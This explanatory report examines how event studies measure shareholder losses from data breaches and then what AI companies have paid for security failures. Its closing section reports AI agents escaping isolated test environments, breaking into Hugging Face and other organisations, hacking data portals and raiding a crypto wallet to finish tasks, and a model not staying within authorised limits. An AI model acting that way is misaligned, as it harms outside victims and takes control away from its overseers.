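The victim's prospects worsen along with its competitors', so part of the fall in its share price is not a cost of this particular breach. If competitors lose 0.2 percent and the victim loses 0.8 percent, perhaps a quarter of the victim's loss reflects expectations about the industry. After the Equifax breach, its two main competitors fell by more than 18 percent and Equifax by 41 percent, so expectations about the industry could have accounted for more than two fifths of Equifax's loss. The calculation is rough because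 competitors may also gain customers from the victim, which would offset some of the fall in their share prices.

### Too few breaches to detect a loss

The power of a study is the chance that it will find a statistically significant effect if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. The number of breaches they need for this is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

d is the true average loss, and σ is the standard deviation of the firms' cumulative abnormal returns. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power target. If a share's daily noise is 2 percent, which is about what the Council of Economic Advisers' results imply, σ over three days is 2 × √3, about 3.5 percent.

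| True average loss | Breaches needed for 80 percent power |
|---|---|
| 2% | 24 |
| 1% | **94** |
| 0.8% | 147 |
| 0.5% | 377 |
| 0.3% | about 1,050 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many breaches. Even more are needed if the share prices of breached companies swing more than usual or move together.

With the same daily noise, the Council's estimate of an average 1.11 percent loss over eight days, based on 14 state attacks, is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. If the true loss were 1.11 percent, a study of this size would find a statistically significant result only about 11 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take around 200 incidents.

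A result that is not significant doesn't mean the loss is zero. Maréchal and colleagues go too far when they conclude, from the lack of a significant effect for other types of incident, that companies should worry only about data breaches. If their 167 incidents were spread evenly over the eleven types, each type would have about 15. A test with 15 incidents has an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss only if the true loss is at least about 2.5 percent, three times the average loss in most samples.

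### Significant results are easier to publish

Publication bias arises when researchers or journal editors prefer statistically significant results, so studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. In a field with many small studies, this can greatly exaggerate the average estimated loss.

Suppose the true loss is 0.5 percent and many teams each estimate it using three days of returns for each of 50 breaches. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.49 percentage points, so an estimated loss is statistically significant only if it is 0.96 percent or more. About 17 percent of the teams would get such a result by luck. If only those teams published, every published loss would be at least 0.96 percent, nearly twice the true loss.

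Mitts and Talley cite a review of research from 2003 to 2015 in which 20 of 25 studies (80 percent) found a statistically significant fall in breached companies' share prices. If the true loss were 0.5 percent, a study would need nearly 400 breaches to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Kamiya and colleagues, for example, had 113. Publication bias could explain the high share of significant results, but so could larger losses in those years or tests that ignored the correlation between firms' returns.

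Publication bias is probably moderate, since several teams have published results close to zero. Many people expect breaches to be very expensive, so a finding that they are not can be interesting enough to publish.

### Other news in the same window

Unrelated news can make a loss look larger or smaller. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters announced that pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical had a serious security flaw. Muddy Waters had already bet against the company's shares, which immediately fell by about 8 percent.

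Abbott Laboratories was buying St. Jude at the time, so investors also had to consider whether the purchase would still go through. Mitts and Talley note that the shares later recovered slightly as the deal looked more certain. The fall and the recovery therefore don't isolate the cost of the flaw.

Researchers can leave out breaches that coincide with earnings reports, as the Council did, but this would exclude the worst breaches if companies bury them in those reports. Such cases seem uncommon. In Brau and colleagues' sample, companies first disclosed only 15 of 215 breaches in quarterly or annual reports. Amir, Levi and Livne found that less than 8 percent of the attacks they studied became known on the day of an earnings announcement, and leaving these out barely changed their results.

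### When the share price recovers

A share price can return to its pre-breach level while shareholders are still worse off. A share that gains an average of 0.05 percent a day makes up a 0.8 percent loss in 16 trading days, even if the breach has permanently reduced the company's value by that much. Without the breach, the share would by then be worth 0.8 percent more than its pre-breach price.

The Council of Economic Advisers warned about studies without a control group, which can wrongly show that a firm's share price fully recovered. The Council thought a convincing long-run study would have to group companies breached at about the same time into portfolios and track those, but it had too few incidents to do so. Lin and colleagues followed 258 breaches for only a month and found no recovery.

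Even if breached companies' share prices later catch up with those of similar companies, the original loss may have been real. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion fine when a breach becomes public, so the company's value falls by $100 million. Nine out of ten such companies escape the fine and regain the $100 million, while the tenth loses another $900 million. The typical company recovers completely, but the average loss is still $100 million, which is the amount a company should consider when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

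Companies that go bankrupt drop out of long-run samples, which makes the survivors' recovery look more typical than it is. A real recovery can come from security improvements that a company made after the breach but could have made earlier to avoid it.

### Large companies and rare disasters

Event studies cover a small and unusual subset of breaches. Mitts and Talley started with 4,580 breaches from 2010 to 2015 but could match just 145 to publicly traded companies. Only about 50 of those companies had enough options trading and enough similar competitors to study.

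Listed companies are mostly large, so their dollar losses are a poor guide to those of other companies. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Romanosky of more than 12,000 incidents, with an average cost of $6 million and a median of $170,000, both far below the Council's figures. Part of the gap arises because share prices reflect expected future losses, which records of past costs leave out. However, small companies may lose a larger percentage of their value. The Council pointed out that intellectual property theft could destroy a business with only one product.

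Private companies have no daily share price, so researchers rely on occasional share sales. Mitts and Talley say that Uber's 2017 disclosure of a data breach led the investor SoftBank to value the company almost a third lower. But Uber's founder had resigned as chief executive that year and London had refused to renew its license, so the breach was probably not the main reason.

Event studies can also miss rare disasters. Suppose one breach in 200 destroys 60 percent of a company's value. These disasters add 0.3 percentage points to the true average loss, but a sample of 100 breaches has a 61 percent chance of containing none of them. Most studies of that size would therefore understate the average loss, and the rest would overstate it. Removing outliers, as Ford and colleagues did with Travelex, lowers the estimate further.

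### The combined effect

The table lists the main errors and gives a rough size for each, based on the evidence and examples above.

| Source of error | Measured loss is usually | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hide severe attacks | Too small | Up to half of the loss missing |
| Cheap breaches never become public | Too large | Unknown |
| News leaks early | Too small | Up to half missing, if breaches leak as much as the stolen earnings news |
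| Investors already suspect a breach | Too small | 5% missing if q is 5%, half if q is 50% |
| Investors expect more trouble for the whole industry | Too large | A quarter of the fall in the example |
| The sample is small | Too small or too large | About 3 percentage points either way with 14 incidents |
| Significant results are easier to publish | Too large | Nearly double or more in the example |
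| Other news comes out at the same time | Too small or too large | Large for one company, small on average |
| Long-run studies have no control group | Too small | A 0.8% loss disappears in 16 trading days |
| Samples contain mainly large companies | Too small in percent and too large in dollars, for smaller companies | Depends on the company |
| Samples miss rare disasters | Too small | 0.3 percentage points in the example |

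For ordinary breaches at large listed companies, the true average loss is probably somewhat higher than the 0.2 to 0.9 percent that most studies find. Including hidden attacks roughly doubled the average loss in the one sample that allows the comparison, and studies may also miss losses that occur when news leaks early. However, publication bias and the omission of secret breaches that cost firms little would make the estimates too high. An average loss of 1 or 2 percent would fit most of the evidence. It could be much larger only if the dark web estimates are right.

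For stolen secrets, the measured loss is probably far too small. The victim may never discover the theft, and if it does, it often has no customers it must notify. Kao and Tadepalli's estimates, though imprecise, suggest that the error could be large, because victims had usually lost far more value before the announcement than in the week after it. A small fall on the day a theft becomes public is therefore very weak evidence that the theft cost the company little. Publication bias is less of a concern for stolen secrets, because Searle and Vivian, who have one of the largest samples, published a result close to zero.

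## Why the loss to shareholders is usually small

Even after allowing for the errors in event studies, an ordinary breach probably costs a large company's shareholders only 1 or 2 percent of its value. Other people may bear most of the harm, the company's bills may be small next to its revenue, breaches may do little harm to anyone, or investors may fail to see the damage. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

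| Explanation | Harm to outsiders | Share price after the first few weeks | Security spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others bear most of the harm | Large | No further fall | Too low |
| The bills are small next to revenue | Large or small | No further fall | Too low or about right |
| Breaches do little harm to anyone | Small | No further fall | About right |
| Investors miss the damage | Large or small | Falls again as costs emerge | Depends on what managers know |

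### Direct costs

Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, examined about 12,000 cyber incidents collected by Advisen, a company that supplies loss data to insurers. He counted costs such as investigating the breach, notifying customers, paying for credit monitoring and dealing with lawsuits. A typical incident cost about $200,000, and most cost less than 0.4 percent of the affected company's annual revenue, according to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016). For comparison, Romanosky cited an estimate that businesses lose 5 percent of revenue to fraud.

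The typical incident also cost about as much as a typical company spends on security in a year. A company that spent $200,000 a year to avoid $200,000 incidents would have to prevent one every year to break even. Companies that spend this much are probably more worried about rare, expensive incidents, which raised the average cost in Romanosky's data to $6 million.

A more recent source, Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), covers about 38,000 US insurance claims with recorded losses, for incidents between 2019 and October 2025. The median cost was $83,000, but a tenth of the incidents cost more than $920,000 and the worst 2.5 percent cost more than $5 million. The median was about $38,000 at companies with revenue below $25 million and $283,000 at those with revenue above $250 million.

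Breaches cost small companies more relative to their size. The cost reached 3 percent of revenue in the worst 10 percent of their cases and more than 7 percent in the worst 2.5 percent. At larger companies, the cost did not exceed 2 percent of revenue even in the worst 2.5 percent of cases.

These figures omit uninsured losses and reputational damage, so they understate what each incident cost. But they also omit claims below the policy's deductible, which makes the typical incident look more expensive than it is.

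Direct costs have been rising. Verizon found the median cost increased by 80 percent between 2019 and 2024, while consumer prices rose by about 23 percent. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025*, which uses the successor to Romanosky's data source, reports an eightfold increase in costs as a share of revenue. Romanosky's 0.4 percent may therefore be out of date, although some of the increase could come from a larger proportion of small companies in the data.

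Insurance and the law both limit what a company pays for a breach. Insurance weakens a company's incentive to prevent breaches, but less so if better security earns it a lower premium. Romanosky suggested that insurers offer such discounts.

Only 6.4 percent of the claims in Verizon's data involved legal liability, with a median cost of about $22,000, though the true share is probably higher because lawsuits can take years. Fewer than 50 cases involved penalties or fines. In a disaster, limited liability also caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares, however much harm the company has caused.

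### What a breach reveals about a company

Direct costs alone would barely move a large company's share price. At companies with revenue above $250 million, the median cost Verizon reports is at most about 0.11 percent of revenue. If such a company earns 10 cents of profit per dollar of revenue and is worth 15 times its annual profit, that cost is less than 0.1 percent of its value.

In a model by Kamiya and colleagues, a company accepts the level of cyber risk that is best for it. If investors, customers and managers already understand that risk, they learn nothing new from a successful attack. The company's only loss is then the direct cost of the attack, and its reputation and policies stay the same. This holds if the company has no trouble raising money and the attack has no lasting effects of its own.

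Investors rarely know so much. Suppose they believe that 80 percent of companies are careful and have a 2 percent chance of a breach each year, while 20 percent are careless and have a 20 percent chance. If they cannot tell which kind a company is, they put its chance of a breach at

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

Careless companies account for 4 of those 5.6 percentage points, so after a breach investors should raise the probability that the company is careless from 20 percent to about 71 percent. That puts its chance of a breach each year at about 15 percent.

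If each breach costs $20 million directly, the company's expected costs rise by about $1.9 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that lowers its value by about $19 million, in addition to the $20 million for the breach that already happened. The loss is larger if customers also conclude that the company is careless and some leave. If everyone had known from the start that the company was careless, the breach would have lowered its value by only about $20 million.

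This kind of learning would explain why shareholders lose far more than the direct costs when attackers take financial data. Kamiya and colleagues' 2020 results include 21 attacks with known direct costs. Together, the companies lost $24.2 billion in market value, while the listed costs of investigations, repairs, lawsuits and penalties came to about $1.2 billion, or 5 percent of that loss.

They also reported that direct costs accounted for only 1 percent of the loss across a larger group of 75 attacks. That figure is misleading because they had cost data for only 21 of them and in effect counted the costs of the other 54 as zero.

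Both groups also include only attacks after which the share price fell, which exaggerates the loss. The researchers' figures imply that the average company in their sample was worth about $59 billion. If breaches had no effect and three-day returns had a standard deviation of 2.6 percent, as in the earlier worked example, the companies whose shares happened to fall would still lose an average of 2.1 percent, or $1.2 billion. The average loss among the 75 attacks was not much higher, at $1.4 billion.

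A fairer comparison includes every theft of financial data, whether the share price rose or fell. Across 118 such attacks, Kamiya and colleagues found an average loss of 1.09 percent, or about $640 million for a company of average size. Direct costs averaged $57 million in the 21 attacks. The $640 million is probably too high, because larger companies tend to lose a smaller percentage, but direct costs could explain the whole loss only if that figure were about 11 times too high.

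Kamiya and colleagues found that after a breach, competitors' share prices fell by an average of 0.37 percent over three days and 0.92 percent over eleven. These companies had no breach to pay for, so the fall is separate evidence that investors learn from breaches.

The smaller losses at companies whose boards oversaw risk also fit the model, because a breach is weaker evidence of carelessness at a company that was visibly trying to prevent one. Lenders may have learned something from the breaches too, since the victims' credit ratings fell by about a third of a notch relative to those of similar companies, although the drop was significant only at the 10 percent level.

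Breaches therefore probably do sometimes damage a company's reputation, but the same model helps explain why the damage is usually small. Many people already assume that large companies will have breaches, so they learn little from another one. Across 47 attacks that took non-financial personal data, the average loss was only 0.23 percent and was not statistically significant.

### Whether investors notice the damage

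Investors do seem to notice breaches. Tosun studied the first announcements of 58 breaches at US-listed companies between 2004 and 2019. Google searches for the breached companies rose around the announcements, while searches for similar companies did not. Trading also increased, mainly because shareholders were selling, and share prices fell significantly the next day.

Tosun attributes the short-lived market reaction to increased attention. Searches are evidence that people were interested, but they don't establish whether investors valued the damage correctly. Many of the people searching may not have been investors, and a burst of attention could as easily push a share price too low as correct one that was too high.

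Some investors pay attention to cyber risk even when no breach is in the news. *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* (Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun, 2023) used the text of quarterly earnings calls to measure exposure to cyber risk at more than 13,000 companies in 85 countries. The measure predicted attacks and was related to share returns, profits and the prices of options on the companies' shares. These relationships are hard to explain if investors ignore the risk altogether.

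Investors might still underestimate damage that takes years to appear. Tosun found that breached companies' research spending, dividends and chief executive pay changed for up to five years, changes that investors could hardly have predicted in the first few days. But no measure of company performance changed significantly. With only 58 breaches, the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

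If investors react too slowly to a breach, the share price should keep falling as the costs emerge. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that after a company reports surprising earnings, its share price often keeps moving in the same direction for several months. But after breaches of customer data, most of the fall happens within a few days, and the evidence of a longer decline is mixed. The victims of espionage in Kao and Tadepalli's study kept losing value for two years after the news. That estimate is uncertain, but it makes slow reaction by investors a more plausible explanation for small initial losses after thefts of secrets than after breaches of customer data.

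### Odlyzko's argument that breaches do little harm

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician and cryptographer at the University of Minnesota, argues in his 2019 essay "Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important" that cybersecurity failures have not done much harm even to society as a whole. Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019) quotes the essay at length.

His main evidence is that the "digital Pearl Harbor" security experts predicted has not happened. For decades, they warned that it would come unless companies rebuilt their computer systems from the ground up. Companies instead patched their systems and gradually increased their security budgets. Hurricane Sandy, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis all did far more damage than any cyberattack had. Most prominent computer disasters came from ordinary bugs and mistakes.

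Companies didn't even use the simple security tools they had. Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that familiar measures could have prevented most of the damaging attacks. He recommends measures such as backups, staff training and two-factor authentication. He argues that if neglecting them were as dangerous as experts claimed, something terrible would have happened by now, and he concludes that the accountants who resisted bigger security budgets were right.

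Odlyzko also thinks better security would do little for privacy, even if it prevented every breach, because most of the loss of privacy comes from companies that deliberately collect and share people's data.

Odlyzko's argument seriously challenges the view that others bear most of the harm from breaches, because he looks at how society as a whole has fared, which includes that harm. Companies' low security spending alone is not evidence that breaches are harmless, since companies that ignored harm to others would also spend little. But if the external cost, E, were enormous, it should be visible somewhere. The Council estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, only about 0.3 to 0.6 percent of the country's output.

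However, a few decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence about how likely rare events are. Even if the chance of one were 2 percent each year, the chance of getting through 25 years without any would be 60 percent. Odlyzko accepts that a digital Pearl Harbor will almost surely happen, but he thinks society should weigh it against other dangers, such as wars and earthquakes, and prepare to recover from all of them.

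A modest total cost also doesn't show that companies spend the right amount on security. That depends on whether another dollar of spending would prevent more than a dollar of harm. Odlyzko's own point that familiar measures would have prevented most damaging attacks suggests that it often would, if those measures are cheap to use.

Odlyzko also makes two exceptions. He told Communications of the ACM that companies with large databases that suffered massive thefts of personal data had underestimated the risk and "now see that they were wrong". He does not expect businesses to withstand a determined attack by a state, just as governments did not expect most citizens to build their own fallout shelters. He leaves defending against such attacks to military and intelligence agencies. His argument is therefore little reassurance about companies that hold something a state badly wants.

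### When a small loss means too little protection

Romanosky thought his low cost estimates could mean either that companies "lack a strong incentive" to invest more in security or that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". The security expert Bruce Schneier chose the first interpretation in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*. He pointed out that the estimates exclude costs to other people, and called the result a market failure that governments need to address.

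Romanosky's data cannot answer the question, because he did not try to measure harm to others. He told eWeek (*RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches*) that he had also excluded reputation and share prices to focus on documented costs.

Harm to others is the only one of the four explanations that gives a well-informed company that serves its shareholders a reason to spend too little on security. If breaches cost a company little relative to its revenue, it is right to spend little on preventing them, just as it is right to spend little on guarding stationery. The same is true if breaches do little harm to anyone. If investors overlook part of the damage, the company's true loss is larger than the fall in its share price, so managers who know this have more reason to prevent breaches than an event study would indicate.

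Investors' mistakes can still lead a company to invest too little in protection if its managers make the same mistakes or their pay depends on this year's share price. Such a company is failing its own shareholders, and better information or a different pay scheme could correct the problem. But a company that ignores harm to others may be serving its shareholders well, and better information would not change its behavior.

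Victims may receive little compensation either because they lost little or because they cannot prove their losses in court, so small legal payments do not show whether a breach harmed others or did little harm. The card issuers' losses after Home Depot's breach are good evidence that others bear much of the harm from stolen card data. There is much less evidence of this for email addresses and similar data, and Odlyzko may well be right about those.

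The Council's comparison between types of breach only weakly supports its view that theft of personal data mainly harms others. Shareholders lost more after thefts of intellectual property than after data breaches, as would be expected if share prices mainly reflect harm to the company itself, but the Council had data on only five thefts of intellectual property.

A more convincing test would compare companies before and after a law made them compensate the victims of their breaches. If the companies then spent more on security, and the total harm from breaches fell by more than the extra spending, they had been spending too little.

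## What AI companies have paid for their own security failures

As far as outsiders can see, AI companies have suffered little from losing their own secrets or their customers' data. The largest known consequences for them followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken into another company. Most of these consequences were delays the companies chose themselves, and fines and lost customers have so far mattered much less.

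Who has reason to penalize an AI company depends on the kind of security failure. If the company exposes customer data, customers may sue or leave. If its AI agents attack outsiders, the victims and the authorities have reason to act, and the company may have to stop testing its models until it can control them. Weight theft is mainly a theft of secrets, and the loss from stolen secrets comes mainly from competitors who use them.

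The evidence consists of single cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have no daily share price, so an event study of either is impossible.

### Stolen and leaked technology

In early 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints a New York Times report. Executives told the staff that April but kept the news from the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI.

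The public learned of the theft in July 2024. Until then no customer, investor or regulator could have penalized OpenAI for it. Three months later, investors valued the company at $157 billion, up from $86 billion earlier that year. OpenAI's sales were growing so fast that it is almost impossible to tell from the increase what the theft cost.

After the theft, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee who worked on preventing harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real reason was political. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

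The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. Fortune reported on March 6, 2024, that prosecutors had charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period he was founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

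A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

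On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

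Google's own loss was probably small. Ding's lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could see the documents and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him without having to decide how much Google had lost. Federal guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses, and the recommended range for Ding was only zero to six months, so the court probably did not attribute a large loss to the theft. The judge exceeded the range because he thought it did not reflect how serious the crime was.

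Ding had an early-stage company and apparently no working supercomputer. An established competitor with its own chips and engineers could have used the same files far more effectively. In Searle and Vivian's data, too, share prices fell much further when a company was among the defendants.

The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent, can't show whether investors penalized the company. Alphabet was worth roughly $1.6 trillion when prosecutors announced the charges. With the 1.5 percent daily noise assumed in the earlier examples, a three-day abnormal return would have to exceed about 5 percent, or $80 billion, to be statistically significant. No plausible estimate of Google's loss comes close. Alphabet was also still facing criticism over historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini, its AI model, and that criticism had pushed its shares down the week before.

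### Leaked weights and code

The nearest public precedents for weight theft are leaks at Meta and the French developer Mistral. In February 2023 Meta began offering the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to criticize how the company had handled the release.

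That July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most companies to use them commercially. A company that gives its weights away loses little when someone leaks them, so the case is a poor guide to how much a leak would hurt developers that sell access to a secret model.

Meta's share price is no more informative than Alphabet's. Silicon Valley Bank failed a week after the leak, and Meta announced 10,000 job cuts two trading days after that. An eight-day event window like the one the Council of Economic Advisers used would include both events.

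Mistral sold access to some of its models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model in January 2024. That June, the company raised €600 million at a valuation of about €5.8 billion. Investors in a young AI company pay mainly for the models it will build next, so losing an old one might not worry them much. Losing the newest model before the company had earned back the cost of training it could worry them far more.

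In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. A thief who copied weights from a developer's own servers would also reveal that the developer could not protect them, and might return to steal the next model.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, but no model weights. It said the mistake had exposed no customer data. The tool depends on a model, so a competitor who copied the code would still have needed a model as good as Anthropic's. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, four months after the leak.

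A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the original's answers (distillation). In September 2026 OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, of doing this on a large scale, but said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the campaign began on July 1 and that OpenAI had stopped it completely by July 28.

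The dates make it hard to estimate how much OpenAI lost. The campaign peaked on July 24 and 25, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, so the busiest days could not have contributed to that model, though they could have contributed to a later one. If a competitor can get much of a model's value through such a campaign, weight theft adds less to the developer's loss, and the developer gains less from guarding only the weights.

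In the latest case, on October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. No court has ruled on the charges, and there is no public estimate of what OpenAI lost.

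### Exposed customer data

The known exposures of customer data at AI companies were fairly mild. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could open a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and some secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it, and it is not publicly known whether anyone else copied the data.

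Italy's privacy regulator restricted DeepSeek's app within days, and South Korea suspended new downloads in February. Both acted on general concerns about how the company collected and handled personal data. Counting these restrictions as a penalty for the exposed database would therefore overstate its effect on DeepSeek, though the news probably did the company some harm.

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, a supplier that tracked how people used one of OpenAI's websites. The intruder obtained names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers who build products with OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the breach did not expose chats, passwords or payment details.

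OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the intrusion there, so Mixpanel lost a well-known customer. This fits the earlier argument that companies can punish suppliers more effectively than consumers can. OpenAI's own customers had less reason to leave, because most of the exposed details were of little use to a thief and OpenAI had already dropped Mixpanel.

We can't tell from either case what would happen if an AI company lost many of its customers' conversations. People discuss illness, legal trouble and unreleased products with chatbots, so losing those conversations could do much more harm than a stolen email address.

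### Attacks by the companies' own agents

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on July 16, 2026, that it had detected an attack carried out by AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's complaint in a later lawsuit.

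OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to Inc. Russia, prosecutors say OpenAI notified dozens of organizations about intrusions by its agents, most of which had not been public before. Kovacs (2026) described further cases in October in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*.

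Anthropic reported similar incidents. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported, and in September it disclosed a fourth. The table lists the main known costs to the two companies afterward.

| Company | What it did | Reported extent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models | Two weeks in the summer | Company statement |
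| OpenAI | Held back its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Company statement |
| OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models again | From late September | Company statement |
| OpenAI | Shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Wall Street Journal report |
| OpenAI | Moved engineers to security work | A quarter of production engineers | One unnamed source |
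| Anthropic | Halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused riskier training | Several weeks | Company statement |

The Hugging Face breach did not cause all of these costs. OpenAI's second pause followed new incidents, some of them on US government websites. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, so OpenAI might have held it back even without the breach. OpenAI has also reportedly delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, but it has not confirmed any link to the incidents.

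Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The delay was meant to prevent an incident, so it doesn't count as a penalty for one.

Likewise, the OpenAI engineers' new work is part of the company's security spending, s, not its loss from the breach, L. If the work was already worth doing before July, the breach only prompted OpenAI to start it, later than it should have. The other work the engineers would have done is a real loss only to the extent that OpenAI now spends more on security than is good for it.

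### The price of a delay

A pause in training can cost a company much more than a fine. Suppose a company's annualized revenue would rise steadily from $40 billion to $100 billion over a year. If a pause stops that growth for two weeks and it then resumes at the same pace, annualized revenue at the end of the year is about $97.7 billion. The company loses about $2.3 billion of revenue during the year, and more later if it never catches up.

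OpenAI's pauses probably cost less than such an example suggests. They covered only part of its work, and customers kept using the models it had already released. Lost profit is also smaller than lost revenue, because running the models is expensive. But the calculation leaves out customers who switch to a competitor with a better model, an omission that matters more when only one company pauses.

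A developer whose weights were stolen might face no such delay, unless a regulator ordered it to stop or managers thought the intruder was still in its systems. OpenAI had to stop because it could not safely continue testing agents that escaped. After a theft, the original model still works, so the developer could keep training the next one while it looked for the intruder. It might even speed up to stay ahead of the thief. The delays in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that theft would be expensive for the developer.

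### Lawsuits and inquiries

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He accuses the company of misleading people about its safety and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

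Bonta blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta also asks for civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe up to $400,000. OpenAI would take in that much in about three minutes if its revenue is $70 billion a year, a figure Axios attributed to unnamed sources. A court might instead count one violation for each person a statement misled, and a million violations would cost each defendant up to $2.5 billion. Surrendering profits or slowing development could cost more than either penalty.

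Other authorities have so far mostly asked questions. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

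Bonta's lawsuit concerns harm to outsiders and what OpenAI told the public. A developer that honestly reported the theft of its own weights would be a less obvious target. Regulators could still act if the developer had promised better protection than it provided, which was the basis of the SEC's remaining claims against SolarWinds.

### Who lost their jobs

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told top executives that the security around the tests was inadequate, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

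The press has linked the breach to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI fired them after an internal review that, it said, found they had broken clear rules on confidential information. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the breach, and that dealing with METR was part of his job. The company denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety or with speaking openly, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which cites the Associated Press.

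Whichever account is right, these dismissals give the executives who set the testing schedule little personal reason to slow it down. They may also make other employees more reluctant to talk to outside investigators.

### Growth after an incident

OpenAI appeared to grow quickly after the breach. Press reports put its unaudited annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September. An increase of 75 percent in under seven weeks is hard to believe, and the reports may have measured different things. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

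A breach can lower a company's value even if the company grows quickly or its share price later recovers. If OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion but would have been worth $1.414 trillion without the breach, the breach cost it $14 billion, even though its valuation rose by 64 percent in six months. An ordinary breach seems to cost a large company about 1 percent of its value, and a loss that small can't be seen in a valuation that changes so much between rare sales of shares.

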